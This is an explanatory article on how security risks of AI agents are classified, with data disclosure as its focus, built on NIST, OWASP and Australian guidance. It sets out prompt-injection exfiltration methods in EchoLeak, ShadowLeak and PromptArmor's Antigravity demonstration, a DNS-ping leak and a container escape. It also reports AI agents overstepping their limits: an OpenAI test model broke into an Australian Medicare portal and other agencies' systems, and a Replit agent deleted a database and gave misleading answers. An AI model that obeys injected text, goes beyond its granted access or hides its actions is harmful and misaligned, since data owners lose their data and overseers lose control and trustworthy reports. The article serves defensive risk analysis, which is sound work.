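# How security risks of AI agents are classified, and where data disclosure ranks among them

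## Basic terms for classifying the risks of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement at each step. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that sends mail, queries a database or runs code. Companies and governments now connect agents to mailboxes, source code and customer records, and several bodies have published lists of what can go wrong. These bodies include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a group of cyber security agencies from five countries, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks.

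Data disclosure occurs when sensitive information reaches a person or system not entitled to it. Some lists of AI agent risks rank it near the top, while others have no category for it. Explaining why requires a few terms, most of them older than language models.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The scaffolding assembles the model's input, checks its output for requests to use a tool, and runs the requested tool. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next output. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) treats this loop as the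 defining feature of an agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists five parts of an AI agent: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. External data sources include web pages, documents and incoming mail. Agents often retrieve this data through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Memory can last for one session or persist across many, as OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) explains, and it holds earlier results and the agent's record of its own steps. In planning, the model breaks a goal into smaller tasks and revises them as results come in.

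This design complicates security because nearly everything ends up as text in the same input, including the user's request, a stranger's email and a note the agent stored last week.

A person reading a chatbot's answer may catch a mistake, but an agent's scaffolding executes the model's output, often before anyone has looked at it. Agents also tend to receive looser instructions. A request like "deal with my inbox" leaves the model to decide which messages matter and what to do about them. NIST's request for information covers systems whose actions affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself, and excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that do not act autonomously.

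A chatbot's answer alone can cause harm, for example by revealing a secret. An agent can also fetch a secret from a place the user never mentioned and send it to someone outside the conversation.

### A mail assistant and a hostile message

Suppose a firm gives an employee an AI assistant that can read the employee's inbox, search the firm's documents and send email. A stranger emails the employee what looks like a routine question about a delivery. Further down, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added an instruction for any AI assistant processing the message to find the firm's latest supplier contract and email it to the stranger's address.

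The employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. When the assistant opens the message, the hidden paragraph enters the model's input along with everything else. The model requests a search for the contract, then an email to the stranger with the contract attached, and the scaffolding runs both requests. The employee gets a summary and may well see no sign that a confidential document was sent.

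*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by the co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a variant of EchoLeak, a real exploit against the Copilot assistant. When the user asks for a summary of an email thread, hidden text in the thread makes the assistant send earlier emails and attachments outside the organization. The user does not have to click on anything.

The stranger's method is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes two forms by the attacker's position. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the instructions in. An employee who typed a request designed to get around the firm's restrictions on the assistant would be doing this. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in something the system will read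 while working for someone else, as the stranger did.

Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from the data it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses defenses people have tried, such as detecting injection attempts or training models to prioritize instructions over data. It describes all of them as overlays on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two", and suggests thinking of the model as a confusable deputy. In security, a confused deputy is a system that someone with less authority can induce to use its authority on their behalf.

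That authority is called the agent's privilege, meaning its access rights to data, tools and systems. The assistant can open the firm's document store even though the stranger cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive privilege: a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. They recommend least privilege, which means granting only the rights a task needs. If the firm had limited the assistant to the inbox, the assistant could not have fetched the contract in response to the hostile message, though it might still have fetched other emails.

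The assistant's actions are an example of tool misuse, in which an agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful or unintended way. The assistant had permission to search and send, so it needed no stolen password or failed access check. OWASP distinguishes tool misuse, which operates "within authorized permissions", from privilege compromise, in which an attacker exploits weak permission management to do things the rules forbid. OWASP's definition of tool misuse involves an attacker, but an agent can also misuse a tool without one, for instance by deleting the wrong folder after misreading a request.

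### Vulnerability, threat, technique, impact and risk

People often use these words interchangeably, and lists of AI risks sometimes mix them. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines them separately. Its definitions were written for information systems in general, but they fit the mail assistant well enough.

A **vulnerability** is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The mail assistant has at least two: the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and the assistant has more access than its job requires.

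A **threat** is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. NIST distinguishes the source of a threat (here, the stranger) from the event (the hostile message). Human error, equipment failure and natural disasters also count as sources.

An **attack technique** is the method an attacker uses, in this case indirect prompt injection.

**Impact** is the magnitude of the harm. For the firm, that depends on what the contract contains and on who now has it.

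**Risk** combines an impact with the likelihood that it occurs. NIST bases likelihood on both the chance that someone or something initiates an event and the chance that the event then leads to harm. A firm might receive hostile messages every day and still face a low risk from them if its assistant cannot send anything outside the firm. NIST's model does not prescribe a formula for combining the factors, so two analysts could agree on every input and still disagree about which risk is larger.

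Security practice also sorts impact by three properties of information. US law defines these properties, and NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* applies them to government systems. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A Clayton State University summary of the standard equates a loss of confidentiality with "the unauthorized disclosure of information", so data disclosure is a plainer name for an old and central concern of the field. When an attacker deliberately causes it, it is usually called exfiltration.

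In the mail example, the contract has lost only its confidentiality, because it is unaltered and the firm can still open it. If the hidden paragraph had contained an instruction to change the payment terms in the stored copy, the contract would have lost its integrity. An instruction to send replies until the mail server stalled would have been an attack on availability.

Incidents are harder to classify when the agent itself counts as something to protect. NIST's taxonomy uses "integrity violation" for attacks that force an AI system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. By that definition, the assistant's integrity failed when it followed the stranger's instructions, just before the contract's confidentiality failed. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, and it gives the theft of a user's information through indirect prompt injection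 as an example of a privacy compromise. An analyst more interested in the hijacked assistant could reasonably classify the same incident as an integrity violation.

### Cause, means and outcome

The cause of the mail incident is what set it off, the instructions in the stranger's message. The means are what the agent did, which was to search for a document and send it, using tools and privileges it already had. The outcome is the resulting harm, the disclosure of the contract.

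An incident's cause, means and outcome can vary separately, though they are easy to confuse because they occur together in a well-known case like this one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions get a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. That has the same kind of cause as the contract theft but a different outcome. If the employee instead asks the assistant to send the contract to "Maria" and it picks the wrong Maria from the address book, the means and the outcome match the original incident, but there is no attacker.

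| Incident | Cause | Means | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract goes to a stranger | Hidden instructions in an email | Permitted search and send tools | Data disclosure |
| Agent downloads malware | Hidden instructions in an email | Download tool | Compromised computer |
| Contract goes to the wrong Maria | Ambiguous request from the user | Permitted search and send tools | Data disclosure |

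NIST's request for information has a separate category for the risk in the third row, that models nobody has compromised may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Australian guidance adds that a malfunctioning tool could leak data without anyone noticing.

Privilege is harder to classify. It is closest to the means, because it determines what the agent can do once something has gone wrong. It does not trigger the problem and is not itself a harm.

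Risks can be listed by any of these, and the choice changes how many entries an incident gets. In an example from NIST's general guide, which long predates language models, a server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A list organized by outcome needs one entry for this, while a list organized by cause needs five. The guide accepts analyses that start from threats, impacts on assets or vulnerabilities, without favoring any of them.

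### Taxonomies and rankings

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, and a ranking orders those categories by priority, based on votes, incident counts or scores. NIST's guide defines risk assessment as "identifying, estimating, and prioritizing" risks. Taxonomies mostly help to identify risks, while rankings record how they were prioritized.

Taxonomies are used most in threat modeling, a structured way of examining a system from an attacker's point of view. In OWASP's account, a team describes the system it is building, asks how it could fail, chooses defenses, and then checks whether the work was thorough enough. Taxonomies help with the second step by listing possible failures. The Australian guidance advises organizations to model threats with up-to-date taxonomies and names OWASP's project on generative AI and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, as sources.

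Testers use taxonomies to check coverage, and classifying risks by cause or by outcome affects how they test. A tester who starts from a cause, such as "indirect prompt injection", knows what to feed the mail assistant but still has to decide what counts as a failure. If the tester starts from an outcome, such as "data disclosure", they know what to look for in the outgoing mail but have to work out how the data might end up there. The wrong-Maria case would probably turn up only in a test that starts from the outcome.

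Rankings help firms decide where to spend money and time. A firm that can afford one new control this quarter must choose which problem to address, and a list of equal categories doesn't help it choose. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language-model applications, says in the announcement of its latest edition (OWASP, 2026) that the project used real incidents "to sharpen how we prioritize risk".

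However, a ranking depends on how its taxonomy divides risks into categories. If a taxonomy splits one large category into four, each part may rank lower than the whole did, even though the danger has not changed. A risk with no category has no rank, which is different from having a low rank.

OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks "sensitive information disclosure" second, behind prompt injection, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The same OWASP project published a list for agents in December 2025, and none of its ten categories is data disclosure. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) discusses EchoLeak but classifies it under "Agent Goal Hijack". Yet an agent that can search a firm's documents and send mail has, if anything, more ways to disclose data than a chatbot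 does.

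## What data disclosure by an agent is and how it happens

Data disclosure occurs when sensitive information reaches a person or system not entitled to it. Sharing a delivery date that the supplier also prints on its website is not disclosure, because the date is not sensitive. Leaving a contract in an unlocked folder is not disclosure if nobody has opened the folder, because the contract has not reached anyone. Entitlement is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because it comes from the data owner's rules, and software often permits more than those rules do. For example, a badly configured server may give a salary file to anyone who asks, but that does not entitle them to it.

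The recipient can be software. If an assistant pastes a firm's confidential contract into an outside translation service, the contract has reached a system the firm never approved, even if nobody at the translation company looks at it.

### What the definition leaves out

Exfiltration covers only disclosures that an attacker causes. It includes a case where an attacker gets an agent to send a firm's contract to a stranger, but not one where the agent mistakenly sends the contract to the wrong Maria, even though the firm loses control of the document in both cases.

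Over-broad access is a weakness, but it may never lead to disclosure. The calendar bot in the Australian guidance has disclosed nothing as long as it tells each user only about their own meetings. But the excess access makes a later mistake or attack more damaging.

Privacy harm is harm to the person the information is about. If the supplier contract does not mention any individual, disclosing it harms the firm's business but not anyone's privacy. Privacy harm can also occur without disclosure. For example, a personnel agent authorized to read medical records might use them to decide who gets promoted, which wrongs the employees even though nobody else has received the records.

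Leakage of hidden instructions is harder to classify. Operators usually begin a model's input with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, and users often get the model to repeat it. This is data disclosure if the prompt contains something sensitive, such as a database password that a developer pasted in, but not if it only tells the model to answer politely. Some firms also treat the wording of their prompts as a trade secret.

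### Injected instructions that send data out

An attacker who plants instructions in something an agent reads needs the agent to find the data and then send it out. The agent can do this by email or through a web address. An address can carry extra text after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can read that text when a request comes in. An agent can therefore leak a secret without sending a message, by opening a page on the attacker's site or loading an image from it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless", since any tool that can make a web request will work. A link containing the secret also works if the user clicks it.

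*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which a crafted email contained invisible instructions to search the user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The research agent sent the request from the service's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. Their demonstration does not show that anyone used the attack on real victims.

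Hostile text can reach an agent through a web page as well as by mail. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The attackers' web page looked like a guide to integrating some software but contained instructions in type one pixel high. The model followed them, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser subagent to send them to a malicious site.

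### EchoLeak

EchoLeak worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organization's mail and documents, even though Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software flaws.

The attacker emailed someone at the target organization and included instructions meant for Copilot. Microsoft had a filter to catch such text, but according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, the instructions got past it. Copilot then drew on organizational data beyond the email and put some of it into a web address that pointed to the attacker.

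Microsoft had two more defenses. Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers, but the attack used a less common link notation that the removal step missed. The page displaying the answer also had a content security policy, which lists the domains the page may contact. The list did not include the attacker's domain, but it did include a Microsoft Teams preview service. The attack sent its request through that service, which passed the data to the attacker when it fetched the attacker's address. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click on anything.

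Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, 2025, fixed the flaw on its own servers, and reported no known use of the attack against customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could have taken data from Copilot by sending one email, but no organization is known to have lost data through it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both describe EchoLeak as an information-disclosure vulnerability, although they gave it different severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10. That description classifies EchoLeak by its outcome, whereas OWASP's heading for it, "Agent Goal Hijack", names what happened to the assistant. Someone counting disclosure incidents from OWASP's headings could therefore easily miss EchoLeak, even though the official vulnerability records would include it.

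### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out private data.

The attack needs three things: untrusted content, private data and external communication. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to get instructions into the model's input. Without private data, the agent may obey the instructions but has nothing worth sending. Without external communication, the agent may collect the contract but cannot send it to the attacker. Cutting off communication therefore prevents the theft but not other kinds of damage, since the hijacked agent could still delete the contract.

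Willison would rather remove a capability than try to detect attacks, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore injected instructions every time. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works.

Removing a capability is harder than it sounds, though, because one tool can provide all three. An email tool gives an agent private data and also untrusted content, since anybody can write to the inbox. If it can also send mail, it provides all three capabilities. Willison gives another example from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Its official connector for AI models could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone may file, and it could publish proposed changes. Restrictions on outgoing communication can also fail. EchoLeak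 got around Microsoft's limits on where Copilot's answers could send requests because one of the permitted services would pass a request along.

Vendors have mostly fixed these flaws by closing the specific outlet attackers used. Willison lists 14 products with the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. These fixes protect a product as shipped, but they do much less for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another's browser tool, because no vendor has checked that combination.

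Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They place the trifecta outside conventional insurance, as a design flaw that requires controls before coverage.

The trifecta fits indirect injection best. A customer might instead type a request directly into a shop's support agent that tricks it into revealing another customer's order. The chat window then both brings in the untrusted content and lets the data out, and the shop cannot remove either function without closing the service. It can still limit the agent to the logged-in customer's orders.

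### Routes that need no injected instructions

Sensitive information can also leak through an agent that nobody has hijacked. Removing one part of the trifecta does little to prevent most of these leaks, and some of them happen entirely inside one organization.

An agent often searches a firm's documents with its own access rights, which may be wider than those of the person asking, so its answer can disclose information that person isn't allowed to see. For example, an employee asks about next year's budget, the search returns a passage from a confidential memo on layoffs, and the model includes it in the answer. The usual remedy is to check the user's rights at every search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check only once, at startup, and then rely on the stored result. An employee who left the finance team at noon could still get finance documents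 from such a system that afternoon.

An agent can disclose data through a memory that several users share. If a department uses one assistant with a single memory for everyone, a manager's question about a planned dismissal may be stored as a note. When a colleague asks a week later who will be available in March, the assistant uses that note in its answer. It is working as designed, because it was built to remember useful facts. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this, but the department would lose some of the convenience of sharing.

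Agents can disclose data through tool outputs and logs. Tools often return more than the agent needs. A lookup for one customer's phone number may return the whole record, which the agent may then pass to the next tool. Logs record all of it. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring every operation of an agent, including its internal steps, but also notes that the logs are large and full of contextual data. A log detailed enough to investigate a disclosure may therefore expose copies of the sensitive material to support engineers who had no access to the original files.

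**Messages between agents.** Some systems divide work among several agents, which send one another requests and results. The guidance warns that agents may send these messages over insecure protocols, which let an eavesdropper read data and instructions in transit. Data can also be disclosed without an eavesdropper if the receiving agent serves people with fewer access rights. For example, if a payroll agent sends a full salary table to a scheduling agent, everyone who uses the scheduling agent could obtain the table.

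Agents prove their identity to other software with secret keys or tokens, which are easier to steal when a firm never changes them or shares one among several agents. A thief with an agent's key can query the firm's database directly, without fooling the model. Any caution that developers trained into the model then offers no protection, and the thief's queries will appear in the database's records as those of a trusted agent.

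**Memorized training data.** Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. If a firm trains a model further on its old support tickets, a customer's address may appear in an answer to someone else. Access rights do little to prevent this, because the address is part of the model, and deleting the original ticket does not remove it.

Few of these routes are peculiar to agents:

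| Route | Does it need an attacker? | Can it occur without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Yes | Yes, in a chatbot whose answers can load images or show links |
| Retrieval | No | Yes, in a chatbot that searches documents |
| Memory | No | Yes, in a chatbot with shared memory |
| Tool outputs | No | Rarely, since the agent decides what to pass on |
| Logs | No | Yes, in almost any software |
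| Messages between agents | No, though an eavesdropper can exploit them | No |
| Stolen keys | Yes | Yes, in any software that holds keys |
| Memorized training data | No | Yes, in any language model |

Only two of these routes are specific to agents, namely messages between agents and an agent's choices about what to pass from one tool to the next. For the other routes, an agent mainly increases the risk, because it usually holds more keys than a chatbot, can reach more data and has more ways to send that data elsewhere. The Australian guidance adds that gathering prompts, company documents and keys in one system makes it an attractive target.

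### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an agent took data from an Australian government website, apparently without being prompted by an outsider. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

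Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach early on the morning of June 19, local time. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password.

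According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also reviewed source code and technical information about the service. OpenAI says the model was looking for the medicine figures throughout and did not access individual patient records.

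OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, two months after it happened, while reviewing old training runs. It had begun that review after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the agency's security staff first saw the message the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who argues that firms using agents internally should assume they would miss such behavior too unless they monitor their agents in real time.

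The breach was data disclosure on either of OpenAI's accounts, though far milder than the theft of medical records would have been. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal holds non-sensitive information about the health service, and statistics of that kind would not meet the definition. Credentials would, but OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether the model accessed any. In its September 10 email, as Information Age quotes it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had done so, but in its public statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later statement is probably more reliable, because it is more damaging to OpenAI and came after more time to investigate. Even on the earlier account, the model had read internal program files and settings that Services Australia did not offer to the public and that could help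 an intruder.

The incident also shows that disclosure does not require an outside attacker. Neither OpenAI nor the prime minister described anyone planting instructions or steering the model. Exfiltration needs an attacker, and the only people involved had asked for a public statistic. The agent was certainly an intruder from Services Australia's side, and journalists wrote of hacking and theft, but calling it the attacker would stretch the term to cover a system that was pursuing an ordinary research question by unacceptable means. Services Australia needed the same defenses whether or not the agent counts as an attacker.

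Willison's trifecta would not have predicted this breach. OpenAI had given the model a research task on the public web that required no private data, so a designer checking the three conditions beforehand could reasonably have concluded that one was missing. The model then obtained private data by breaking in. Withholding private data from an agent protects that data only if the agent stays within the access it was given. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, which limit what a model can reach regardless of why it tries.

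The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, and whether each case counts as disclosure depends on what the agents were entitled to access. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that agents found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to download survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how far those totals should have been accessible, since that depends on the health agency's own policies. The fact that the key worked shows only that the software allowed the download, not that the agents were entitled to the data. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a public map supplied every visitor's browser with credentials, and a model used them to obtain system settings and logs. The bureau presumably meant those credentials only for drawing the map, so this seems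 to be disclosure. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public, so this was a failed intrusion without disclosure.

### Hard cases

Suppose a firm bars its assistant from the payroll folder, but the assistant opens a payroll file while looking for a phone number. It doesn't use the contents or share them with anyone. This still meets the definition of data disclosure, because the assistant is a system that the firm's rules bar from seeing the file, though the impact may be close to zero. If the firm had approved access to every folder when it installed the assistant, the same act would be over-broad access, and disclosure would occur only if the contents reached someone else.

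The distinction matters even for one file and one reader, because the firm would need to fix a failed rule in the first case and create a missing one in the second. Even when the agent reads the file silently, the text enters the model's input, so it may travel to an outside company's servers, and a copy may stay in a log. The Medicare agent did not report its intrusion to anyone either, but it would be strange to date the disclosure to August, when a person at OpenAI finally read about it.

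Suppose an agent includes a database password in a message to a contractor, who has not used it. Disclosure has already happened, because the password is itself sensitive information and the contractor has no right to it. The firm can often prevent further disclosure of the database's contents by changing the password quickly, a remedy that has no equivalent for a leaked medical record. A password on a public page that nobody has found is exposed but not yet disclosed. The firm should change that password too, since it can rarely be sure that nobody has found it.

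The definition is hardest to apply to harmless facts that become sensitive in combination. For example, a consultant with guest access to a firm's calendars, room bookings and travel plans asks the firm's assistant what the finance director is working on. The assistant finds four meetings with a bank, a trip to the city where a competitor has its headquarters and a room booked for a law firm, and answers that the firm is probably preparing to buy the competitor. The consultant was entitled to see every entry, and no document states the conclusion. If the conclusion is correct, sensitive information has reached someone not entitled to it, and checking access rights document by document would not have prevented this.

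It is less clear whether the assistant would have disclosed data if it had only listed the entries and left the consultant to work out the rest. Counting that as disclosure would make almost any release of facts suspect, since someone might combine them. A workable test is whether the data owner restricts the combination as well as the separate facts. Statistical offices do this when they withhold figures for very small groups. If only one patient in a village takes a medicine, the village's total spending on it reveals part of that patient's medical history, even though the total is an aggregate statistic.

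## Classifying risks by attack and failure type

Two of the main classifications of agent risks help engineers understand how a security incident happened so that they can prevent another. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists ten ways in which agents fail or attackers subvert them. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, records the steps attackers take against AI systems. ATLAS includes data exfiltration as one of the attacker's goals, while OWASP's list has no heading for data disclosure of any kind, so disclosure appears under several of the other headings.

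### How OWASP compiled its list

OWASP's generative AI project published the agentic list in December 2025, after more than a year of work. According to an OWASP press release (2025), the list had over 100 contributors, including researchers, technology vendors and organizations that use agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, say there were hundreds. A board of outside experts, including members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, reviewed the drafts. OWASP also held a public consultation, and Sotiropoulos says those consulted included the UK's NCSC, Airbus and JPMorgan.

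The contributors built on OWASP's earlier work on agent threats and chose entries with known incidents in mind. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten categories and insist that the risks are not theoretical. This is slightly overstated, because some of the six were researchers' demonstrations. Neither the post nor the press release describes a vote, an incident count or a scoring formula, so the contributors seem to have relied on expert judgment informed by cases.

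### The ten categories

Each category has a code from ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list.

Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers attacks that change what an agent is trying to do, usually through text that the agent reads. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, but a hijack doesn't have to disclose data. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, describes a calendar invitation containing a "quiet mode" instruction that makes a firm's agent favor the approvals that cause the least friction. These approvals all stay within the firm's policy, but the firm would not have wanted them.

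In Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as a request to delete old items and provide a summary. An attacker's crafted input makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its ordinary email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the firm.

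The tool misuse in Giskard's example is harder to spot. A coding agent has permission to use "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds. To ping a computer by name, the agent's machine must first look up the name, and that lookup can reach a server the attacker runs. An attacker can therefore steal a secret by getting the agent to ping a series of invented names that together spell it out.

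Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers agents with authority they should not have, often because another agent passed it on. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant has a powerful GitHub access token and accidentally passes it on when handing a task to a second agent with fewer rights. An attacker can then ask the second agent to make a private code repository public, which the agent can do because it has the token.

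Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) come from components that somebody else made. Agents often load tools, prompt templates and connections to other agents while running, so the developer may never have inspected what the agent is using. *ASI04*, a working draft of the entry, gives the example of a fake connector for the email service Postmark that secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. The draft distinguishes this risk, where somebody poisons or impersonates a tool before the agent uses it, from tool misuse, where the agent misuses a tool it was explicitly given.

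Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) occurs when an agent writes or runs unsafe code during a task. In a demonstration by the firm Positive Security, a routine task led the early agent Auto-GPT to a web page controlled by an attacker. Auto-GPT followed instructions on the page to download and run a script. The attacker's commands then escaped the container, a sealed-off environment meant to confine the agent, and ran on the host computer.

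In Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and later trusts. In an attack on Google's Gemini, crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still influenced its behavior weeks later. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. For instance, an attacker might register a fake agent using a copy of a real agent's description, and other agents would then send their instructions to the fake one.

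In Cascading Failures (ASI08), one fault spreads through connected agents. For example, a monitoring agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, the downstream agents accept the alarm, and together they shut down parts of a healthy network.

Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers cases in which people's trust in a confident agent is exploited. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that says a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

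Rogue Agents (ASI10) depart from their intended purpose because an attacker has compromised them or their behavior has drifted. OWASP's example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

These categories overlap. The fraudulent payment began with a poisoned memory, so it could also go under ASI06. In another case, an attacker put an instruction to wipe users' computers into the source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an update, but the instruction failed to run as intended. OWASP's working draft classifies this as a supply-chain attack, while its launch post lists it under tool misuse. Both fit, because the attacker tampered with a component to turn the agent's tools against its users.

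The attack on the GitHub connector, which Willison uses to illustrate the lethal trifecta, also fits more than one category. OWASP classifies it under supply chain. In Willison's account, the hostile text can arrive in a public bug report, which would make the attack an ordinary case of goal hijack. The number of incidents in each category would therefore depend on who classified them.

### Whether the numbering is a ranking

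On its summary page, OWASP (2025) describes the list as identifying "the most critical security risks" facing agents. The ten therefore rank above any risks the contributors left out, but neither the summary nor the launch announcements rank the ten against each other.

The entry numbers also changed during drafting. The working draft on supply chains has ASI04 in its heading, but the same entry appears in the text as ASI07 in one place and ASI17 in another. This is weak evidence that the numbers don't rank the entries by importance, since editors ranking them would have renumbered them too.

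Sotiropoulos's advice on priorities varies with the kind of agent. For an assistant built into a vendor's product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the presentation recommends focusing on goal hijack (ASI01), memory poisoning (ASI06) and human trust (ASI09). For networks of agents that span several organizations, it recommends focusing on ASI07, ASI08, ASI04, ASI03 and ASI10. The second list omits goal hijack, which would be odd if ASI01 meant the greatest risk to all agents. The codes are best read as identifiers, and a firm that cites them as an official ranking is claiming more than OWASP has in its announcements.

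### Least agency

The list also introduces a principle OWASP calls "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, least agency limits what it may decide and do without asking anyone.

A mail assistant with limited access can still violate least agency. If the firm restricts it to one employee's inbox but lets it send mail without approval, a hostile message could make it forward the inbox to a stranger. Under least agency, the firm might let the assistant draft messages but require the employee to approve any that go outside the firm. The employee could also catch the contract addressed to the wrong Maria, provided they read the address.

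Requiring users to approve an agent's actions does not prevent every disclosure. EchoLeak sent data out through a web request rather than an email, so there was no outgoing message to approve. People also get used to clicking "yes", and ASI09 covers attacks that exploit their trust in agents. An assistant that asks about every step saves its user little work, so a firm has to decide which actions require approval.

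Least agency is also relevant to the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's agent kept looking for another way in after a website refused it the data. A rule requiring the agent to stop and report back after a refusal would have limited its agency without changing its access rights, although OpenAI would still have needed a way to enforce it.

### OWASP's longer catalog

A longer OWASP document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, supports the ten categories. OWASP updated it to version 1.1 alongside the agentic list so that the two would match. According to Fidelis Security, a security vendor, the document lists 17 threats, coded T1 to T17. A team can use the ten categories to find the general problem and the longer document to work out what to test.

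Suppose a firm wants to install an outside developer's connector in its mail assistant. The relevant category is ASI04, and the working draft of that entry links it to four threats in the catalog:

- For T2, Tool Misuse, the team would test whether a compromised connector could make the assistant take harmful actions that still look authorized.
- For T11, Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks, it would inspect the connector's software for hidden backdoors. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's machine.)
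- For T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, it would check whether anyone could alter the description that tells agents what the connector does.
- For T13, Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems, it would look for a way that a compromised agent could enter through the connector and stay.

The catalog's threats can fall under more than one of the ten categories. For example, T2 has almost the same name as ASI02 but also falls under ASI04. Disclosure has no separate entry in this mapping either, despite the extra detail. Exfiltration appears under T13 as something a rogue agent might do.

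### Recording an attack step by step

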